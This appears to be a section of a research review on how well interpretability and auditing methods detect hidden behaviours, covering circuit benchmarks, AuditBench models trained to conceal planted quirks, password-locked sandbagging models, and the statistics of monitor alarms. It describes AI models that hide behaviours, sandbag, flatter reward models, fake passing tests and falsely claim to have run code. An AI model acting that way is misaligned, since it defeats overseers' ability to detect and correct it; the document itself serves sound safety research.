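*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the closest thing to a shared standard for circuits in ordinary language models. It covers four tasks: working out who received something in a sentence with two names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its four ordinary models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on test questions the researchers have not seen.

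Since nobody knows the true circuits in these four models, the benchmark measures faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Let m be the strength of a model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with every component disabled. If the full model's preference is 5, the disabled model's is 1 and the circuit's is 4, then f is 3/4, so the circuit recovers three-quarters of the behaviour.

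Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness, f, for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the model's connections. Their first score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. This area can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may do better than the whole model. Their second score is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is 0 for a method whose circuits always match the model, including its mistakes. The second score seems better suited to safety, where the components that push a model towards a bad answer are often the ones of interest.

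The table shows results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark. The first column of scores comes from a fifth model, which Mueller's team trained to contain a known circuit for the names task. Those scores are AUROCs, so higher is better. The others measure distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

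| Method | Known circuit, names task (higher is better) | GPT-2, names task | Qwen 2.5, names task | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP, using average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
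| Isolating Path Effects | not tested | 0.02 | 0.57 | not tested |

Several methods come close to a perfect score on the names task, which researchers have studied for years, but do worse on the hard science questions. A method can also be excellent on one model and poor on another. The method in the last row scores 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, not far from the 0.72 for random scores. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method validated on one model will work on its successor.

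The methods compare differently on the known circuit than on faithfulness. EAP using average values ranks the true connections better than the second version of EAP, yet looks far worse on GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark disables components by replacing their values with those from a contrasting input, as the other versions of EAP do when they search for circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods. One known circuit is too little evidence to conclude much about these particular methods, but a circuit with almost perfect faithfulness could still contain the wrong connections.

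The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a specific concept inside a model, such as the country a city belongs to. A method that learns from labelled examples did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons, which they are meant to improve on.

### When several circuits fit

Faithfulness alone is too weak a requirement, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Researchers also ask for minimality, meaning that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, and completeness, meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. To check completeness, they can remove the same components from the circuit and the full model and see whether both change in the same way. If the full model still produces the behaviour but the circuit doesn't, the model probably has a backup pathway that the circuit lacks. Faithfulness tests can miss such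 a pathway, because it may be inactive until the main one is disrupted.

Even these requirements may not single out one circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Of its six components, one computes b, two compute a, two compute "a or b but not both", and the last always gives 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are 1, so its output always equals b.

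The component that computes b is a perfectly faithful circuit by itself. So is a circuit made of one component that computes a and another that computes "a or b but not both", because combining them cancels a and leaves b. Both components of the pair are necessary. The two circuits reproduce the network's behaviour on every input, yet they share no components and give different explanations of how the network works. Choosing the smaller circuit may not identify the right explanation, because a trained network doesn't necessarily rely on the smallest mechanism available.

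Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of evidence determines a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of it. With probes and autoencoders, many different explanations can fit the same recorded activations, and restricting the kinds of explanation researchers accept may help. With circuits, the network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to test the network with more targeted interventions. The dispute over group operations was easier to resolve, because the proofs of Wu and colleagues could distinguish a fuller explanation from two partial ones.

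Non-identifiability matters more for some uses than for others. An engineer who wants to predict or correct a behaviour can work with any circuit that gives the right predictions. But if a model has two pathways, either of which is enough for it to deceive its users, and an auditor finds only one, a monitor on that pathway would miss deception that used the other.

### What the new proofs certify

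In 2026, two teams developed circuits with mathematical guarantees. Researchers normally check a circuit on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. If the proof succeeds, the circuit matches the model, within a stated tolerance, on every input in a continuous region, such as all small alterations of a given image. They can also prove that the match holds across a range of replacement values for the disabled components. On the image-recognition networks they tested, tiny changes were enough to break circuits found by ordinary sampling.

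Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackle a different weakness, which is that a discovered circuit can change when researchers swap a few of their examples for equivalent ones. They run an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and count how often it includes each component. A component that the method nearly always includes is certified as in the circuit, one that it nearly always excludes is certified as out, and the procedure abstains on the rest. With high statistical confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

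r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

Here τ is the required level of agreement, and p is the probability of leaving out each example. If τ is 91 per cent, the guarantee covers five changes when p is 90 per cent but none when p is 50 per cent. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the method gives consistent results from a small fraction of the data. Anani and colleagues report that their circuits for GPT-2 needed up to 80 per cent fewer connections than uncertified ones, with the same or better accuracy.

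An auditor could check either kind of certificate without trusting the developer's judgement, which is an advantage over a persuasive diagram. But a stable circuit need not be correct, because a method that returned the same wrong components whatever examples it received would pass the stability test. The guarantee of Hadad and colleagues rules out a circuit whose output strays from the model's within the chosen region, but it does not cover inputs outside that region. Neither proof establishes that a circuit is the only one that fits, or that a human label such as "detects deception" describes it accurately.

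### From small networks to frontier models

The makers of artificial tests usually argue that a method that fails them will also fail on larger models, but that passing them does not show it will work there. *InterpBench* acknowledges that its networks are very small and contain only one circuit each, but argues that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that autoencoders that fail under ideal conditions are unlikely to work under real ones.

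Success on artificial activations may partly carry over to real language models. The artificial activations reproduce several patterns already seen in real models, including which types of autoencoder do well and the gap between autoencoders and supervised probes. But Chanin found that the results can depend heavily on how the artificial data is built. Across reasonable designs, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal test and the true quality of the features ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only the design that gave +0.90 would have recommended the test, even though it was useless under the design that gave −0.10.

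The null tests show more directly why validating a score on small models isn't enough to trust it on large ones. In the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found that the scores told the two apart. As Heap and colleagues moved to larger models, the gap narrowed until the score no longer told them apart.

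The best evidence that understanding a small network can teach us about others comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. The circuits for simple programming tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The models maintained their performance on a task when everything outside its circuit was disabled, but did much worse when the circuit itself was disabled.

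In a sparse model studied by Gao and colleagues, one circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close its brackets wrongly. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger support than a faithfulness score, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure that had played no part in constructing it. However, they have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier models.

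Current frontier models differ from all these test cases in more than size. The benchmark tasks have short answers, and each question comes with a contrasting version that researchers can use for swaps. It isn't obvious what the contrasting version would be for an AI agent that spends a day on a software project and may be hiding its aims. Tests on small networks are therefore most useful for rejecting methods early and with little effort. A developer can also run null tests on the frontier model itself, by scrambling its weights or steering it in random directions, but these can only expose false findings. Researchers usually need a large language model with a planted behaviour to measure how often a method misses something real in such models.

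## Do the methods find behaviours planted in language models?

In tests on language models with planted behaviours, interpretability methods have made the behaviours easier to find in some models and harder to find in others, and well-organised prompting has usually worked better. It is less clear how far these results apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

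In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one version, they had a Claude model act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, added 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained Llama to imitate Claude's replies. In the other, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. When they told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

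Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. To stop the confessions, the researchers used an automated red team to extract them, then rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rate to about 1 or 2 per cent. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

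A method can't find a behaviour that training failed to plant, so the last step is to check that each model shows its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and another model graded the replies. All 56 models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. The researchers built a second set of models on the smaller Qwen3 14B. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) later filtered models from this second set by preregistered criteria for how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen, and ran their experiments on seven.

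Training can also plant behaviours by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their KTO models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened because of a bug that had put a user's message where the model's reply should have been in about 11 per cent of the KTO training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. If they had missed the bug, a method might have flagged these models as odd because of the stray messages rather than the planted behaviour.

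### Games with human investigators

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large one in 2025. They trained a model to please its reward model, the automated scorer that stands in for human raters during training, even where the scorer rewards things people do not want. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe the task as uncovering 52 biases of the scorer, and note that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams detected the hidden aim. Teams could use several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the aim by inspecting which features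 were active.

The model in this game had a hidden aim, so the result is evidence that skilled teams can find one. It doesn't show how often they would report a hidden aim in a model that has none.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their game, run largely by AISI researchers, was about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Supplying the password restored the missing ability, which gave the researchers their ground truth. Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was a two-space indent in the description of the available tools.

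The remaining three models were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that the red team had made look larger by adding layers that do nothing.

The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It estimated at least a 90 per cent probability that each innocent model was sandbagging, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated these probabilities, because the rules required high confidence to win.

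The blue team trained its probes on honest and dishonest role-play, much like the probe that Natarajan and colleagues found to depend heavily on context. The probes worked on Cedar, whose probe scores were well above those of a trusted reference model on many tasks. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when they supplied the password.

The blue team gave this result little weight. They had tested the probes on held-out statements and on models instructed to underperform, and the second test showed that Oak's probe was broken. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary chats. So the best evidence in this phase came from a white-box method, and the team set it aside because they had no good way to tell a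 correct reading from a spurious one. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at which words triggered the probes would have helped, but that high, justified confidence would still have been difficult to reach.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's rose so much that the team put the probability of sandbagging at 96 per cent. The team also cleared Maple but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, and finished with two models right out of five. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but the team had run out of time to try it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was the most successful technique in the game. Although it requires access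 to a model's weights, it isn't an interpretability method, because it draws no conclusions from the model's activations. It also produces false positives, such as Baobab's 10-point gain on a science test.

The rules made the game easier for white-box methods in one respect by forbidding the red team to train its models against white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew which models had the planted behaviour. They found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether a blinded team could have used them without also flagging models that lacked the behaviour. With only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team, they did not try to estimate error rates.

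Investigators do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to conceal it, and flagged neither of two innocent models. The result supports the claim that a current Claude model is not openly sabotaging the company, which is narrower than claiming that it is not sabotaging the company at all.

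### AuditBench's automated investigator

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools by giving them to an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent can always chat with the model under test and change that model's instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a second model judges whether any is right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

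With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs (about 37 per cent in the March results, published before the retraining). Three black-box tools raised this above 50 per cent. The best, at 58.0 per cent, has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Another, at 53.2 per cent, uses a technique introduced by Marks and colleagues, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation. The third, at 51.6 per cent, supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In each tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

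White-box tools had mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average effect of five such tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Success rate with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
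|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9 per cent, up from 40.2 |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost unchanged, at about 34 per cent |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

One tool was harmful almost everywhere. Steering the model towards honesty cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

The most impressive white-box result concerns one version of a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The scepticism was planted with documents, and the model was trained by imitation not to confess it. In March, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the agent found this behaviour in 88 per cent of runs with an activation oracle and in none with chat alone. When they repeated the experiment, the agent found it in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and 1 of 16 with chat alone. Reading activations can evidently reveal something that the agent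 misses in ordinary conversation. But this is a favourable case, because the model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools. Two of the black-box tools also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted. The model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

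This ranking of tools is less certain than one might expect from the number of runs. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens tools always read activations from the same 50 general questions, so the agent could not apply them to a conversation it found suspicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even when it was new, and a more capable investigator might make better use of white-box evidence. However, the scoring was lenient for every tool. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent lost no credit for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. AuditBench therefore measures something close to sensitivity and gives little information about false positives, which defeated the human team in the sandbagging game.

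### From evidence to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by passing each tool's output to a classifier that judged whether it pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents often left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have had the model continue raw text, it never did. This technique reliably reveals some of the behaviours, but agents found those in only about 15 per cent of runs until the researchers added the helper model that writes the prompts. Agents also used tools badly, for instance by supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

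Noisy tools distract the agents. One configuration gave the agent summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Honesty steering was more harmful, because steered models often reported misalignment that they did not have.

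Even an agent with the right evidence may fail to think of the right hypothesis. One model has a planted behaviour of faking success on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This can also happen with black-box evidence, as when Petri's summaries plainly described one model's mounting enthusiasm but agents mistook it for flattery.

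The human team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem with its probes, although it ignored the correct reading because it distrusted them. In both cases, testing the tool alone would have overestimated how much it helped. A developer that wants to rely on a method therefore has to test it with the people or agents who will use it. Better agents may narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, but then a result from one investigator may not hold for the next.

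### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Several later methods compare a model before and after fine-tuning, an approach known as model diffing. Kocher and colleagues do this with a model's outputs alone. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For a text x and a token v, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_after(v, x) − ℓ_before(v, x),

where ℓ is the logit. They run both versions on ordinary web pages, record the tokens whose logits rise most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else. On a model with many planted biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of them. The method outperformed an earlier one based on activations, and continued to do so when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text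 as relevant text.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on AuditBench that compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference. It substantially outperforms previous methods on models trained on documents, but stays near the baseline on those trained on conversations. The black-box method amplifies differences between the two models' logits and matches the white-box method's performance. It can also work without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference instead.

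Investigators can find a hidden behaviour more easily when they can compare versions of a model than when they have only the final one. Szablewski and colleagues found that their strongest results generally required a reference model, and they point out that many frontier models have no natural one. A developer can keep earlier checkpoints, but the training between two checkpoints may change thousands of things at once, whereas a planted behaviour is often almost the only difference between a test model and its reference.

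### Does planting make the task too easy?

The main objection to planted-behaviour models is that a method might score well on them by detecting that someone had recently trained them on a narrow topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 planted-behaviour models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded how fine-tuning had changed the activations on texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. An AI agent could identify what the model had been trained to do from these changes alone, far more often than an agent limited to prompting could. Ordinary training draws on varied data with many objectives and would probably leave weaker, more scattered traces. The researchers advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

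Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They made 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, in which it learns to prefer some answers to others. They also used the finished models as teachers for 96 student models from a different family, which learned only from their teacher's replies.

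Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time, on average, in the models that the researchers had trained directly, and about 11 per cent of the time in those trained by the realistic method. The rate was 16 per cent for the students overall, but only 6 per cent for those whose teachers were trained on preferences after the original training had ended. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to detect, and that students do not inherit this style. Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had hoped. Across eight comparisons, it made the quirk clearly harder for the oracle to detect in two, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

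The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous. But the quirks were about equally strong in the models with high and low scores, so outward behaviour does not explain the difference in scores. The experiment gives no single figure for the sensitivity of activation oracles, and a developer that tested its method on one kind of planted model could overestimate its sensitivity several-fold. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models made in many ways, including students, and matching the models on how strongly they show the behaviour.

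A second complaint is that planting a behaviour damages the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many models with planted behaviours follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the originals. Some also repeat their training data unprompted. Of 18,584 replies from AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B and trained on documents, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although the models' instructions mentioned neither. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of praising people.

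One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from the Llama models, and that the Qwen models had trouble reasoning because the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning. Another reader thought the evidence of general damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow some instructions less well, but agreed that the planted quirks were too obvious for a demanding test of auditing.

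If the Llama models leak in the same way, the leak probably helps black-box tools more than white-box ones. Having a model continue raw text is an obvious way to recover documents it has memorised, and this tool found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on the Llama models trained on documents. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on those models, so neither black-box nor white-box methods are clearly better where the task is hardest.

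Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so investigators had no written plan to find. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to the investigation and resist it. Researchers cannot check which is more likely without confirmed natural examples of strategic deception.

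### Faults that nobody planted

Less sinister faults do arise naturally, and some of them are hard to trigger. Kane and colleagues used two to check a method that had first worked on planted models. An investigator trains a small, random fraction p of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, it should pick it up more readily than a model that does not. They measure

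R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and e(1) is how strongly it shows it after training on all the parameters.

The first natural fault was in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Kane's test prompts did not elicit these false claims, but other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that did. The same search found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The second fault was in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. Limited training brought out this behaviour more readily in Gemma than in two models that don't have the tendency.

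This is better evidence than another success on planted models, though it supports a method that trains the model instead of interpreting its activations. The investigator also has to suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Researchers could test probes, autoencoders and activation oracles on the same natural faults. This would avoid the traces that planting leaves, but the test could include only faults that someone had already brought out by prompting. Planted models remain the only source of ground truth for behaviours that prompting has never revealed.

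## How much evidence would justify relying on a method?

A developer that tests a method on planted behaviours gets a score, such as 14 found out of 14. Before relying on the method, the developer has to work out which error rates that score supports and whether they are low enough for the decision. Some people skip even the test. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. Fifteen reported difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or assumed that they were. Most respondents used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, so people who work with probes or circuits may have better habits.

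### What a perfect score supports

Suppose a method finds all of n planted behaviours. If its true sensitivity is s and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is sⁿ. A method with a sensitivity of 80 per cent would find ten out of ten about 11 per cent of the time, so ten out of ten does not rule out 80 per cent. By the usual convention, we rule out any sensitivity that would give a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value left solves sⁿ = 0.05, so the 95 per cent lower bound on sensitivity is

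s = 0.05^(1/n).

A perfect score on 29 cases therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent. It takes 59 cases to support 95 per cent and 299 to support 99 per cent. If the method misses one case, it takes 46 cases to support 90 per cent and 93 to support 95 per cent.

Published results look weaker by this standard. Treutlein and colleagues caught all three overt saboteurs they tested, which supports a lower bound on sensitivity of only 37 per cent. They flagged neither of two innocent models, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as 78 per cent. The fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues worked on all seven of their AuditBench models, which raises the lower bound on sensitivity to 65 per cent. However, Kane's team had excluded six other models that showed the intended behaviour on half or fewer of the prompts meant to trigger it, so the bound applies only to behaviours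 more pronounced than that.

The formula also assumes independent cases, and planted models often come in families. The 56 main models in AuditBench are 14 behaviours in four versions each. If a method found all 56 and they were independent, its sensitivity would be at least 94.8 per cent. If a method that finds one version of a behaviour always finds the other three, there are really only 14 cases, and the bound falls to 80.7 per cent. For anything in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction,

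effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22, and the bound is roughly 87 per cent.

A perfect score gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same, but less successful runs give a hint. With chat alone, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across its four versions, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. This clustering by behaviour suggests an effective number well below 56. Repeating each investigation 16 times gives a more precise estimate of how much the agent's results vary by chance, but adds no new behaviours. The 56 models also amount to only one case for judging whether a method will work on a different base model, because they all started as Llama 3.3 70B.

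### Alarms when the danger is rare

A sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent sound good enough for an alarm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and the alarm reads a million conversations. It catches 90 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are real, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are bad and f is the false-positive rate,

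share of flags that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. With the same error rates, if one image in 100 is synthetic, about 48 per cent of flags are correct. The difference between 48 and 0.9 per cent comes entirely from how rare the target is.

Whether it is tolerable for only 0.9 per cent of flags to be real depends on what happens to each flag. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 840 hours to find those 90 conversations. If a second automated check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 81 of the bad conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags would be real. That is a good reason to follow a probe that takes little compute with a separate check, as OpenAI does with its GPT-5.6 models. The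 second check helps less if both wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, such as fiction about criminals.

For half of the first alarm's flags to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. To support that figure, a developer would have to run the alarm on more than 33,000 independent harmless conversations without a false flag. The imaginary probe at the start, which flagged none of 10,000 honest answers, might still have a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent. At that rate, and with 90 per cent sensitivity, only 23 per cent of its flags would be real.

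Developers more often report AUROC, which scores how well a monitor ranks bad cases above harmless ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), from Alibaba Cloud, tested how useful this score is for judging a monitor that will be used as an alarm. On two benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, they caught 64 and 72 per cent of the cases they were meant to detect. On a third benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests whether text hidden in a tool's output can hijack an AI agent, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases that included a successful hijacking. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when a monitor does badly at the strict thresholds an operator would use.

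Reading the activations added a great deal on the first benchmark, where a monitor that used only the text caught 38 per cent, and Gao does not conclude that activations are useless.

Operators also have to decide what counts as one case. An alarm that reads an agent's activations at every step has many chances to be wrong about the same harmless task. If it misfires on 5 per cent of steps and the steps are independent, it will misfire at least once in 40 per cent of ten-step tasks. An accurate false-positive rate per step can therefore mislead the people who review the tasks. The developer also can't count ten steps from one task as ten independent cases when setting the threshold. By the same arithmetic as for sensitivity, Gao needed 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold for 5 per cent false alarms and 29 for 10 per cent. One of the four tests had only 23, so Gao set no threshold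 there rather than report an alarm that never fired as a success.

### What a clean audit leaves behind

A claim that a model has no hidden fault needs the opposite calculation, which starts from the models the method did not flag. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a hidden fault. It audits the model with a method that has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A perfect score on 14 independent behaviours would support about that level of sensitivity. Among 1,000 such models, the method would pass 20 of the 100 faulty ones and 855 of the 900 others. A clean result therefore leaves a probability of 20/875, or about 2.3 per cent, that the model has a hidden fault.

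The answer depends on the starting estimate of how likely the model is to have a hidden fault. That estimate is a judgement, because nobody has a record of how often frontier models have hidden faults. Given the same evidence, someone who began at 1 per cent would end at 0.2 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent would end at 17 per cent. Two people who agree on everything about the method could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

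A harder problem is that the 80 per cent sensitivity comes from planted behaviours, but the developer needs the figure for natural ones. The table changes only the sensitivity, keeping the 10 per cent starting estimate and the 5 per cent false-positive rate. The middle rows use rates from the tests on planted models, as if each also applied to natural faults.

| Sensitivity to natural faults | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a hidden fault after a clean audit |
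|---|---|---|
| 80% | The assumption above | 2.3% |
| 58% | Best tool on AuditBench | 4.7% |
| 41% | Activation oracles, quirks planted directly | 6.5% |
| 11% | Activation oracles, quirks planted by the most realistic method | 9.4% |
| 5% | A method that flags faulty and sound models equally often | 10.0% |

So the same clean report could cut the risk to less than a quarter or leave it where it was. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audits clinical models with planted gender and race biases, gives more evidence that the choice of test models matters. Black-box auditing succeeded far more often on models that tended to state their bias (a correlation of 0.79). For white-box evidence, the pattern depended on the bias. One white-box tool found less evidence of gender bias in the better-made models, meaning those that had kept more of their original chat quality.

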